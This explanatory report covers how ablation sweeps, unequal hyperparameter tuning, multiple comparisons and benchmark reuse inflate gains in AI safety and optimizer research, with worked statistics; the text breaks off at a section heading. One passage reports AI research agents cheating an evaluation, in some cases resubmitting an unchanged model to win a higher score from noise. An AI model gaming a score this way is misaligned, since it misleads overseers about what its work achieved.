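# How large ablation sweeps can mislead research on AI safety methods

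## What an ablation sweep is and what it is taken to show

An ablation is an experiment in which researchers remove or replace one part of a method and measure how the result changes. New methods in machine learning usually combine several ideas, and ablations are the standard way to find out which of them are responsible for the improvement. Papers on AI safety methods, such as ways of training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, often include a table of ablations, and readers use it to decide which parts to copy and which to drop.

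The word "ablation" comes from biology, where it means removing part of an organism. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) credits its use for technical systems to Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, who argued that removing a module from a complex system could reveal what the module did. Engineers often do not know what each module does, even in systems they designed.

In interpretability research, which studies the inside of trained models, "ablation" also means deleting part of a trained network and watching how it behaves. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes how later parts of the network adjust when an earlier part is deleted, so this kind of ablation can understate what the deleted part did. This report uses "ablation" in Newell's sense, where researchers change the method and run it again, usually by training a new model.

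### A table of variants

Take an invented paper. Its authors propose a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a harmful answer out of a model that normally refuses. The defence is a recipe for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and it has four components, a component being one separable part of a method:

- a filter that drops ambiguous examples from the training data
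- an extra loss term, which is a penalty on harmful answers added to the quantity that training minimises
- jailbreak prompts mixed into the training data
- a schedule that lowers the learning rate towards the end

The authors compare their method against a baseline, meaning an existing or simpler method, which here is ordinary fine-tuning on refusals. They attack every model with the same 200 harmful prompts and report the attack success rate (lower is better), which is the share of prompts that produce a harmful answer.

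| Variant | Attack success rate | Harmful answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 31% | 62 |
| Full defence | 12% | 24 |
| Without the filter | 14.5% | 29 |
| Without the loss term | 21% | 42 |
| Without the jailbreak prompts | 17% | 34 |
| Without the schedule | 13% | 26 |

The authors write below the table that "every component contributes." This is arithmetically correct, since each removal raised the attack success rate, but removing the schedule raised it by only two prompts.

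Ablation tables are so standard that *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, includes one as a writing exercise. The sample table adds three modules one at a time, and accuracy rises from 61.2 to 66.2, 67.2 and then 67.7. The agent has to write the paragraph explaining that the first module matters most and the other two add a little.

The invented table has six rows, but the authors trained 45 models to fill it. They tuned two of their defence's hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training. They tried eight learning rates with five weights for the extra loss term and kept the best of the 40 results. They ran the baseline once, at a learning rate from an older paper, and each of the four ablated variants once, at the settings that had worked best for the full defence. Together, the 45 runs are a sweep, a set of runs that varies components, hyperparameters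 or both. A method's tuning budget is the number of trials, or the amount of compute, spent on finding good hyperparameters for it. Here it was 40 trials for the defence and one for the baseline.

Every run used a single seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the data. The authors picked the best of their 40 settings using the same 200 prompts that appear in the table. Those prompts come from a benchmark, a shared test on which many groups compare their methods. The authors kept no held-out set, which is data used neither for training nor for choosing between variants.

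None of this is fraud. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a tutorial for new researchers, describes ablations run on one seed at one setting as a common failure. But the printed table shows almost none of this. In a second exercise from *Act As a Real Researcher*, the agent reads 150 experiment logs, works out which configurations the table leaves out, and judges whether the omissions amount to cherry-picking.

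### Three claims from one table

Readers take at least three different claims from such a table, and the evidence for one does not carry over to the others.

The most modest claim is that the whole defence beats the baseline. It rests on two rows, 31% against 12%, and is only as good as the baseline. *AutoTuneBench* (2026), a study of AI agents that speed up the software for running language models, gives a clear example. The best version of one GPU routine ran 10.6 times as fast as the naive file the agent started from, but only 2.03 times as fast as the fair baseline, which was the one the search had actually improved on.

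"Every component contributes" is a component-level claim, meaning a claim that a named component causes a stated part of the gain. It can be false even when the defence beats its baseline, because the defence may win through good tuning while one of its components does nothing. A component can also help a defence that would still lose to a properly tuned baseline.

Saying that every component contributes is a weaker claim than saying which contributes most. Most readers of the invented table would readily make the stronger claim and rank the loss term first. *YouRA* (2026), a paper on an AI research agent with four components, removed each component in turn and compared the scores over 30 matched cases (three underlying models, ten tasks each). Every removal lowered the overall score, and all four drops stayed statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests, so the weaker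 claim holds up on those tasks. But in tests of whether one drop was larger than another, the corrected p-value was 1.000 for every pair, so there was no evidence for any ranking.

The most ambitious claim is that the component will also help on another model, against another attack, or in someone else's defence. Readers often care most about this claim, but the ablation table provides the least evidence for it. Krishnamachari points out that a clean ablation measures a component's contribution on one benchmark, and does not establish that the component would help on a different one or that the components work independently of each other.

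In ordinary classification, a test on one dataset can give a result far from the average across many. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026) examined threshold tuning, which means moving the cut-off score for a "yes" classification. On a credit-card fraud dataset, tuning changed the F1 score (a measure that balances false alarms against misses) of random forests, a common type of classifier, by −0.002. Across 45 tasks, the average change for random forests was +0.101, with a wide spread. This was the largest average gain among the four model families in the study, so someone with only the fraud data would have dropped tuning for the family that benefited most. For the other three families, the fraud result was similar to the average across the 45 tasks.

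### Four sources of error, and what more runs do to them

Unequal tuning occurs when researchers search harder for good settings for their own method than for the baseline, so part of the gap in scores comes from the extra search. Multiple comparisons are a problem because the more differences a team tests, the more likely some are to look real by luck, and the best of many noisy results tends to overstate its true value. Seed variance is the spread of results when only the random seed changes, and a difference smaller than that spread may disappear when someone reruns the experiment. Benchmark overfitting occurs when gains on a reused test do not carry over to new data of the same kind.

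All four could affect the invented table. The baseline had a fortieth of the defence's tuning budget, and the ablated variants ran at settings chosen for a different configuration. The 12% is the best of 40 scores. Nobody knows whether a new seed would change a row by two prompts or by twenty. Safety tests also have a second source of randomness besides the training seed, because a model samples its answers. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often prompts flipped between refusal and compliance across repeated samples. The average flip rate was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1, where sampling is more random.

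Whether more runs help depends on how the authors use them. Suppose they can do 44 more. If they use them all to try further settings for their own defence, the headline number improves but all four errors get worse. The tuning ratio rises from 40 to 1 to 84 to 1, the winner is now the best of 84 noisy scores and so is more likely to have won because of a lucky seed, and the authors have looked at the same 200 prompts another 44 times.

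They could instead use 20 runs to tune the baseline and 24 to add four seeds to each of the six rows. This would bring the tuning budgets closer together and give each row a spread against which to judge a two-prompt difference. A final test on 200 fresh prompts would correct for much of the overfitting without additional training. These changes would probably make the headline number less impressive.

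Some papers report how tuning effort was divided between the new method and the baselines. *SORA* (2026), a paper on adversarial training (training a model on inputs altered to fool it), states that tuning many of the baselines took at least as much time as tuning the new method, which used the same hyperparameters on all datasets.

A run can also reduce one error while increasing another. If the authors tune the baseline on the same 200 prompts, the comparison becomes fairer, but the extra reuse makes the benchmark less reliable. How much this matters is debatable. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) found significant overfitting on every benchmark it examined, but it defends comparing models that were both tuned on the test set, provided the authors disclose the tuning.

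Safety research already has sweeps far larger than 45 runs. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents propose and train 1,601 methods against ten problems such as deception and jailbreaks, training each method for about half an hour on one GPU. When they compared the agents' best methods with ideas from human researchers, they warned that the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods and therefore "biased upwards". They also caught 39 cases of cheating. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score from noise.

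The same study used other runs well. The researchers hid one benchmark from the agents and used it to choose among the leading methods. They then tested the chosen method with Petri, an automated audit they had not used to select it.

Their ablation of the agents' own working set-up is weaker evidence. Removing the forum where agents shared results cut the score from 23.3% to 17.1%, and removing the literature review cut it from 29.4% to 20.7%. They call the result "suggestive" because each condition was run only once. The intact set-up also scored 23.3% in one comparison and 29.4% in the other, a difference about as large as the effect credited to the forum.

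### The source of the gains

Before the current wave of safety papers, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, listed failure to identify the source of empirical gains among four bad habits of the field. They wrote that authors too often propose many changes without proper ablations when only one change produced the improvement. The paper then looks like more work than it was, and readers believe they need every change.

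Their main example is a study by Melis and colleagues of neural networks for modelling language. It found that a series of published improvements, credited to new architectures, came from better hyperparameter tuning. When all the models were tuned equally well, the plain LSTM, a design that had hardly changed since 1997, performed best. An ablation table in each of those papers might not have exposed the problem, because such a table compares variants of the new method with each other, and the fault lay in the comparison with the old one.

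Lipton and Steinhardt called ablation "neither necessary nor sufficient" for understanding a method, and sometimes impractical because of the computation it requires. It is not necessary because researchers can also gain understanding by testing how well a result holds up under changed conditions or by examining a model's errors.

A plain ablation can make a tool seem to matter little when it has large effects that offset each other. Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, removed a translation tool from an AI agent that writes database queries. In one setting, success fell by 6.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The tool wrote queries, and in doing so it also showed the agent the names of the database's tables and columns. By giving the agent those names another way, the researchers could separate the two effects. Access to the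 names raised success by 24.9 points, while the tool's own contribution lowered it by 18.3 points.

There is a case for sometimes skipping ablations. Lipton and Steinhardt concede that the 2012 paper behind the breakthrough in image recognition combined several techniques without ablations, that some of these techniques later proved unnecessary, and that waiting for the ablations might have done the field more harm than good. They still wanted reviewers to prefer a paper with one simple idea and two reported failures over a paper that gets the same improvement from three ideas and never separates their effects.

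*AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) found that nearly half of all submissions from 2023 to 2025 to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, received at least one review that mentioned ablations. It also sampled 50 papers whose reviewers had suggested a specific ablation. For 41 of them, the authors accepted the suggestion and added the experiment in their reply or a later revision. When authors add an ablation to satisfy a reviewer, they are unlikely to both repeat it with different seeds and retune the baseline.

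False results of this kind do more harm when the method is a safeguard. An engineer who adopts a useless speedup will soon notice that training is still slow, whereas a useless defence can look fine until somebody attacks it. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, warn that the resulting false sense of security affects both policy and deployment decisions. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, add that alignment research lacks safe feedback loops, because a developer may release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. Outside checks also seem to be rare. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, found none that cited an independent replication, audit or external attack test of its central claim.

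## How picking the best of many runs creates false gains

Suppose a team invents 20 components for a defence and none of them does anything. The team adds each one to the baseline and tests whether the change in score is significant at the 5% level. Each component has a 5% chance of a false positive, which is a significant result with no real effect behind it. If the tests are independent, the chance of no false positives across all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the team has about a 64% chance of finding at least one component that appears to work.

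In a real sweep the tests are rarely independent, because the team compares every variant with the same baseline run. If that run happened to go badly, many components look good at once. With 20 tests at a 5% false positive rate, the average number of false positives is still one, but the chance of getting at least one falls below the 64% for independent tests. The false positives cluster, so most sweeps contain none and a few contain several.

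### How far ahead the luckiest variant looks

Luck also distorts the size of the gains in a results table. Every measured score is a true value plus an error, so picking the highest score partly means picking the largest lucky error. The winning score therefore tends to overstate the true value, an effect called the winner's curse.

In the simplest case, k variants have the same true value and independent errors that follow a bell curve. On average, the winner's score then exceeds its true value by the standard deviation of the noise times the expected maximum of k standard normal draws (from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). If Φ(x) is the chance that one draw falls below x, the chance that all k do is Φ(x)^k. The expected maximum is therefore k ∫ x Φ(x)^(k−1) φ(x) dx, where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022)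 gives the general formula, which a computer can evaluate numerically.

The table below converts this into points of score using noise of 4.1 points (4.08 before rounding). Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) calculated this figure in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* for an attack that succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts.

| Variants tried | Expected maximum (standard deviations) | Expected false lead (points) |
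|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 7.6 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 10.2 |

So the best of 20 useless variants looks, on average, 7.6 points better than it is. This false lead grows fastest over the first few variants. It is already 4.7 points with five, and going from 20 to 100 adds only 2.6.

Picking the best of many runs can make a useless component look useful in an ablation table. The invented jailbreak defence's 12% attack success rate on 200 prompts was the best of 40 results. The best of 40 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.16 standard deviations from the mean. If all 40 settings were equally good and their errors independent, a true rate of about 18% would therefore typically produce a best result of about 12%. But each ablated variant had only one run, so its result didn't benefit from this selection. Removing a useless component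 would, on average, give the true 18%, making the component appear to contribute six points. Removing the loss term raised the rate by nine points, but the other three removals each raised it by less than six.

Real systems can show larger gaps than this. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions, four rewrites at a time, and keep the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of questions. With 16 questions in that set, the final score on them was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points. They also tested GEPA, a published program for improving prompts, starting from a prompt that was already good. With 16 questions, the apparent gain was 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. These loops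 reused the same questions in every round, so the excess reflects repeated selection rather than a single pick.

### What shared prompts change

The 7.6-point figure assumes that each variant's luck is independent. In practice, researchers usually test every variant on the same prompts. If those prompts happen to be easy to resist, all the variants score better, so this shared luck doesn't add to the gain from picking the best one.

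Each variant's error therefore has a part it shares with the other variants and a part of its own. Only the second part produces a false lead. If the correlation between two variants' errors is ρ, the second part's standard deviation is √(1−ρ) times the total error's. The 7.6 points therefore shrink to 5.4 at a correlation of 0.5 and to 3.4 at 0.8.

The correlation to assume depends on how differently the variants behave. When Hu and Tang compared rewritten instructions with the current one, roughly 44 to 60% of the noise variance was unshared. That would leave a false lead of 5.1 to 5.9 points in the example.

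Other cases show a much smaller effect. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) audited their own AutoML tool, which chooses and tunes models automatically. The tool had scored dozens of candidate models on the test data and reported the best score. From the test set sizes and an estimated 40 candidates, they calculated that this could inflate accuracy by up to 1.30 points, but they measured an inflation of only 0.27. They attribute the difference mainly to the candidates sharing test data, which is probably right, but some of it has other causes. Their calculation used the approximation √(2 ln k) for k candidates, which is too high when k is small, and their re-run reached a median of only 16 candidates. Using the exact value for 16 draws lowers the prediction to about 0.85 points. They also measured the inflation against a model that had already won on separate validation data, which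 is a tougher comparison than an average candidate.

Using the same prompts for every run doesn't reduce noise from the training seed if each run uses a new seed. It also doesn't help when authors copy a baseline's score from another paper that used different prompts.

### Why unequal tuning has the same effect

Suppose a team gives one of two identical methods 50 tuning trials and the other 5. If the trials differ only by noise, the first method's best score is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the true value, and the second's is 1.16. The first method therefore leads by an average of about 1.09 standard deviations, or 4.4 points with the noise used above. It also wins ten times out of eleven, because each of the 55 trials is equally likely to be the best and 50 of them belong to the first method.

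Tuning also brings real gains, because some learning rates are better than others. In Hu and Tang's model, the true scores of the settings have spread s and the noise has spread e. The winner's lead over the average setting is then part real and part luck, in the ratio s² to e². If both spreads are 4.1 points, the best of 20 settings leads the average by 10.8 points, of which 5.4 are real and 5.4 are luck.

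Testing on fresh prompts removes the half of the gain that came from luck. The half that came from tuning remains, even with new seeds, because the tuned model really is better. But that remaining gain isn't evidence for the new method, since the baseline might have gained just as much from the same search. Only comparable tuning of both methods can show whether the new method is better.

Zhang and Zhao separated the effect of picking the winner on the test data from the effect of unequal computing time. Under their original procedure, their tool outscored two established competitors on 59.4% of the 143 datasets they later re-ran. After they fixed the procedure, it had the best score on 34.3%, and its leads over the competitors were no longer statistically significant. Picking the winner on the test data accounted for only 4.8 percentage points of the drop. They attribute most of the rest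 to unequal computing time. On the full collection of 513 datasets, their tool had used a median of 120 seconds despite a nominal limit of 60, while one competitor had used 62.

The original result against one competitor had a p-value of 9.5 × 10⁻⁴⁶, where a p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference. This was overwhelming evidence that the scores differed, but the procedure had produced much of that difference.

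### The expected best result at each budget

*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed that researchers make their tuning effort visible by plotting the expected best validation score against the number of tuning trials. They can estimate this curve from the trials they have already run.

Suppose five random trials score 30, 31, 33, 36 and 40. With a budget of one trial, the expected best score is the average, 34. For larger budgets, let F(v) be the share of the five trials that score v or less. The chance that the best of n trials scores v or less is F(v)^n. With two trials, the five scores have probabilities of 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25 of being the best, so the expected best score is 36. With five trials, the expected best score is 38.4.

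When they drew these curves for real models, some crossed. To sort film reviews into five grades of sentiment, they ran 50 trials each of logistic regression (a simple classifier) and a convolutional neural network. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets under about 10 trials, and the neural network had the higher score for larger budgets. Researchers who ran five trials of each would probably have reached the opposite conclusion from those who ran 50.

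An unequal comparison is easier to interpret when the method with the smaller budget wins, because tuning it more would not change the result. If the method with the larger budget wins, the cause could be the method, the budget or both. Readers usually can't tell which case they are looking at. In a sample of 50 papers from a 2018 conference on language processing, Dodge and colleagues found that only 10% reported the number of trials.

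They acknowledge that giving each method the same number of trials doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Researchers may know from experience where to search for a familiar method's best settings, and one method can need far more compute per trial than another. The curve also uses validation scores, so both lucky errors and real improvements raise it.

The curve is an estimate. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the original formula is biased and tends to give estimates that are too low, and they derived an unbiased version. In the example above, the unbiased version averages the better score over all ten pairs of different trials, which gives 36.5 instead of 36.

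Sampling variation can matter more than the choice of formula. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) drew two samples of 25 trials from the same experiments on two text classifiers. One classifier overtook the other in the curves from only one of the samples. They developed confidence bands that show how much a curve could change with a different sample. For two versions of the language model DeBERTa, 48 trials each were enough to separate the bands, which gave strong evidence that the newer version was better at every budget.

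### Three corrections applied to one list

Statisticians have standard corrections for running many significance tests. Suppose a sweep of 20 components gives p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.03 and 0.04, with the other 15 above 0.05. Without correction, five components pass the 0.05 threshold. The table shows the limit each correction sets for those five.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
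|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0025 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.0025 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.0025 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 |

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests and applies the resulting limit, 0.0025, to all of them. One component passes.

Holm's method compares each p-value, starting with the smallest, with 0.05 divided by the number of tests remaining, so the limits are 0.05/20, 0.05/19 and so on. It stops at the first failure. Here 0.001 passes and 0.004 fails, so again one component survives. Holm's method never passes fewer components than Bonferroni and sometimes passes more. For example, a second p-value of 0.0026 would have passed under Holm but not under Bonferroni.

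The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sets a limit for each p-value by multiplying 0.05 by its rank and dividing by 20. It finds the last p-value in the list that is within its limit, and passes that one and everything ranked above it. Here, that is the third p-value, so three components pass.

The procedures pass different numbers of results because they control different errors. Bonferroni and Holm keep the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false positive in the whole list, at or below 5% however the tests depend on each other. Benjamini-Hochberg controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. Its guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. Krishnamachari recommends Benjamini-Hochberg as the default for authors who run many tests and report which ones were significant. Bonferroni or Holm makes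 more sense where a single false positive would be a serious problem, for example if a developer will rely on whichever component passes.

None of the three corrects the size of a gain. Passing a threshold is a form of selection, so the gains that pass are still too large on average. Hu and Tang consider a change that lowers the true score by exactly one standard deviation of the noise. A team that keeps whatever scores better will keep this change about 16% of the time. With noise of 4.1 points, the change then appears to raise the score by about 2 points, when it actually lowers it by about 4.

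### Choices that nobody counts as tests

All of these corrections depend on the number of tests. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that the true number can be large even when researchers run only one, because they would have run a different, equally sensible analysis if the data had come out differently. This worried Gelman and Loken more than fishing, where someone tries many analyses and reports the best, which is how most people imagine the problem.

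Gelman and Loken compare two psychology papers on women's menstrual cycles, both published in the same journal in 2013. One defined peak fertility as days 6 to 14, compared it with all other days, and reported an overall effect. The other compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25, left out the rest, and reported opposite effects in single and married women. Both found significant results. Gelman and Loken don't accuse either team of cheating, and they note that each choice could have seemed like the only natural one to someone looking at one dataset.

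Researchers writing a safety paper face similar choices. They might judge harmful answers in three ways, save four checkpoints (copies of the model from different stages of training), and report either all the prompts or only the hardest ones. That makes 24 possible versions of one comparison. The versions overlap heavily, so the chance of a false positive is well below the 71% that 24 independent tests would give, but still well above 5%. The researchers may look at only one version, choosing the last checkpoint because an earlier one "hadn't converged", but they might not have given that reason if the earlier one had scored better.

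*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured evaluation errors across 2,047 datasets and found that the choice of metric changed the ranking of models on 31% of them. Picking the best random seed raised the AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking) by 0.045 on average. This gain disappeared once datasets reached about 5,000 rows, far more than the few hundred prompts in a typical jailbreak test.

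Disclosing every analysis helps, but Gelman (2016) argues in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* that it isn't enough, because a valid p-value also depends on what the researchers would have done with different data. The direct way to settle what they would have done is to write down the metric, checkpoint and prompts before running the experiment.

### Power, and whether exploration needs correcting

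Corrections can throw away real discoveries, as many researchers object. If a component's real effect gives it an 80% chance of passing an ordinary 5% test, a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests lowers that chance to about 41%. Restoring it to 80% takes about 90% more data.

Hu and Tang's experiments support the objection when the aim is to search for improvements. On a question-sorting task with 16 test questions, they compared loops that kept any rewrite with a better score against loops that kept only rewrites that passed a 5% significance test. The held-out gain from the stricter loops was 7.4 points lower for a small model and 12.3 points lower for a larger one, because these loops rejected too many good rewrites.

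A team looking for promising components can reasonably test 20 of them without correcting for multiple comparisons, provided it treats the results as leads. Gelman and Loken take a similar view, saying that in most of their own projects they could never have formulated their most important hypotheses in advance. Where new data is easy to get, they suggest following an open-ended experiment with a second one whose analysis is fixed beforehand. They describe a psychology team that did this after finding a large, significant effect. The team estimated that the repeat had a better than 99% chance of detecting that effect, but the result was not significant (p = 0.59).

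An alternative is to analyse all the comparisons together in a multilevel model, which pulls each estimate towards the group average, the noisiest ones most. This reduces both inflated gains and false positives. Gelman had earlier co-written a paper arguing that such models usually remove the need to worry about multiple comparisons, but he admitted in *In one of life's horrible ironies* (2014) that he now spent a lot of time worrying about them. The models are also hard to use on most ablation tables, which have only a few rows, because with so few comparisons the results depend heavily on the model's assumptions.

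For most safety papers, the second experiment is the more practical choice, because new prompts are easier to get than data on new wars or financial crises. If only the best of the 20 components is tested on fresh prompts, there is only one comparison, so no correction is needed. If three are tested, the Bonferroni limit is 0.017, instead of 0.0025 for all 20. The fresh test still has to be large enough. When Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions of their 16-question loops on 64 unused questions, the average bias disappeared and the typical error in the reported gain fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error was still about as large as a typical gain, and they estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

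## Optimizers for language models: speedups that shrank when the baseline was tuned

Optimizers are the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. They are not a safety topic, but they show the effect of unequal tuning clearly, because researchers can measure the outcome precisely and several teams have re-run the published comparisons on a large scale.

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), and the loss measures how badly it predicts. At each step, the training program computes the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight moved a little. The optimizer uses the gradient to update the weights. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), multiplies the gradient by a number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights. It uses the same learning rate for every weight, which works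 poorly in language models because some parts of the model have much larger gradients than others.

Adam gives each weight its own step size. It keeps a running average m of the weight's recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and moves the weight in proportion to m/√v. AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Leaving out a few numerical corrections, its update is

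new w = w − η · m/√v − η · λ · w

where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the weight decay. Ranganath (2026), in *Navigating LLM Valley*, a survey of the field, describes AdamW as the reference optimizer for most current language-model training and the default baseline for new optimizers. Its main drawback is memory, since m and v take up about 8 GB for every billion weights.

Many researchers have claimed to beat the optimizer AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) lists ten such claims, one of a 1.4x speedup, eight of 2x and one of 3x. A 2x speedup means reaching the same loss with half the training. Few developers had switched, even though a real 2x speedup would save a lot of money. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, made up over 95% of the cost of the language model DeepSeek V3.

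### A sweep with a well-tuned baseline

Wen and colleagues first posted their study in September 2025 and revised it in October 2026. They compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. In their main runs, they also varied the amount of training data from 1 to 8 times the Chinchilla ratio. An earlier study had found that this ratio, about 20 tokens per parameter, makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation.

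They tuned the optimizers in three phases. The first used coordinate descent, which changes one hyperparameter at a time. For each optimizer, they started near the settings in its original paper, tried a range of values for one hyperparameter, and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They then moved to the next hyperparameter and continued until no single change helped. They did this for six combinations of model size and data.

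In the second phase, they covered six more combinations but retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted with scale. AdamW had four of these (learning rate, warm-up, weight decay and batch size), while Muon, one of the strongest new optimizers, had one, the learning rate.

A full sweep of every optimizer at 1.2 billion parameters would have cost too much. In the third phase, they therefore fitted a formula that predicts each hyperparameter's best value from the model size N and the amount of data D:

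h(N, D) = α · N^(−A) · D^(−B) + β

The researchers checked the formula with one full sweep of AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, and the settings the formula predicted gave a loss within 0.003 of the best.

To convert another optimizer's loss into a speedup over AdamW, they fitted a curve of AdamW's loss against the amount of data. They used the curve to estimate how much data AdamW would need to match the other optimizer's loss, then divided that by the data the other optimizer had used.

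### Where the twofold speedups came from

Several of the earlier papers took their AdamW baseline from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. On a model with 100 million parameters, Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in that recipe and made AdamW up to twice as fast, a speedup as large as those claimed for most of the new optimizers.

They went through the earlier comparisons and found a different weakness in several of them:

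| Optimizer | Claimed speedup | The original comparison |
|---|---|---|
| MARS | 2× | AdamW ran at a low learning rate, though the paper's first version noted that a higher one made it much better |
| Muon | 2× | AdamW ran at a learning rate of 0.0008 to 0.0009, and some comparisons came before the learning rate had fully decayed |
| SWAN, DION | 2×, 3× | Training stopped short of the Chinchilla ratio, where this type of optimizer may have a larger lead |
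| SPlus | 2× | The learning rate stayed constant throughout training, which is unusual |
| Soap | 1.4× | The authors tuned AdamW separately |

The speedup claimed for Soap held up best. In the new sweep, Soap was 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on the 300- and 520-million-parameter models.

The Sophia paper also claimed a twofold speedup for its optimizer, and it did tune AdamW's learning rate. But its code did not fully shuffle the training data, which made high learning rates unstable. The best learning rate for AdamW in that code was therefore much lower than it would be with proper shuffling. With shuffled data, Sophia had no significant advantage on models below 500 million parameters.

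A comparison can still be unfair when every optimizer gets the same settings. Lion, an optimizer that uses less memory than AdamW, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, whereas AdamW worked best with about 0.1. A researcher who set both to 0.1 would put Lion at a disadvantage.

Less prominent settings can matter this much too. In one example with 300 million parameters, AdamW reached a loss of 3.298 before tuning. Doubling the warm-up (the early period in which the learning rate rises) and halving the batch size (the amount of text per step) lowered the loss to 3.263. Muon reached 3.224 with the same model size and data. Its lead over the untuned baseline was 0.074, nearly twice its lead of 0.039 over the tuned one.

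### What was left of the speedups

No optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the largest gains came on the smallest model. At 1.2 billion parameters and 8 times the Chinchilla ratio, the best speedup was only about 1.1. The leading optimizers, Muon, Soap and Kron, transform a layer's whole gradient matrix, whereas AdamW scales each weight's update separately. The table shows the final losses for the 1.2-billion-parameter model. NAdamW is AdamW with a small change to how it averages gradients.

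| Data (multiple of Chinchilla ratio) | AdamW | NAdamW | Muon | Soap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2.905 | 2.902 | 2.886 | 2.940 |
| 2× | 2.836 | 2.833 | 2.827 | 2.829 |
| 4× | 2.787 | 2.785 | 2.780 | 2.783 |
| 8× | 2.752 | 2.749 | 2.748 | 2.749 |

In the bottom row, Muon's loss is only 0.004 lower than AdamW's, barely more than the 0.003 that the researchers treated as too small to matter when tuning. By their own formula for AdamW's loss, a 0.003 reduction there is equivalent to training on about 6% more data, so imperfect tuning could account for much of the remaining 10% speedup. NAdamW does almost as well as Muon, which also includes NAdamW's change, so this row gives little support to the claim that Muon's matrix operation causes the gain. The evidence for that claim is much stronger on the smaller models.

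The remaining gain may also have little practical value. The speedups are measured in tokens rather than time, and the matrix operations can lengthen each step by up to about 10% even in a good implementation. Across ten benchmarks, the AdamW model averaged 67.15, the Muon model 66.98 and the NAdamW model 66.70.

Tuning at this size favoured the baseline. At 1 times the Chinchilla ratio, AdamW had 20 runs, Muon had two, and NAdamW and Soap had one each at predicted settings. The predicted settings seem to have failed for Soap's 2.940 result, since Soap beat AdamW in every other row. The true advantage of the new optimizers may therefore be slightly larger than 1.1 times.

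The ranking of optimizers also depended on when in training the researchers compared them. The loss curves of different optimizers could cross several times as the learning rate fell towards the end of training. Some settings lowered the loss quickly at first and then stalled. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only finished runs.

The paper also reports that Soap and Kron overtake Muon at 8 times the Chinchilla ratio, but this is less certain because the three optimizers finished within 0.002 of each other at all three smaller sizes. The data show that Muon lost its early lead, but not which of the three is best.

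The study doesn't settle how Muon compares with AdamW in larger models. Wen and colleagues fitted formulas to their results and predicted that, at 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens of data, Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW, with a loss of 2.573 versus 2.571. The 0.002 difference is smaller than the formulas' typical errors of 0.003 and 0.005, so the prediction is effectively a tie.

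Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its very large model Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon. This shows that Muon can work at a scale far beyond 1.2 billion parameters, but measuring its speedup there would require training a second model of the same size with well-tuned AdamW.

### Another careful sweep, with a different ranking

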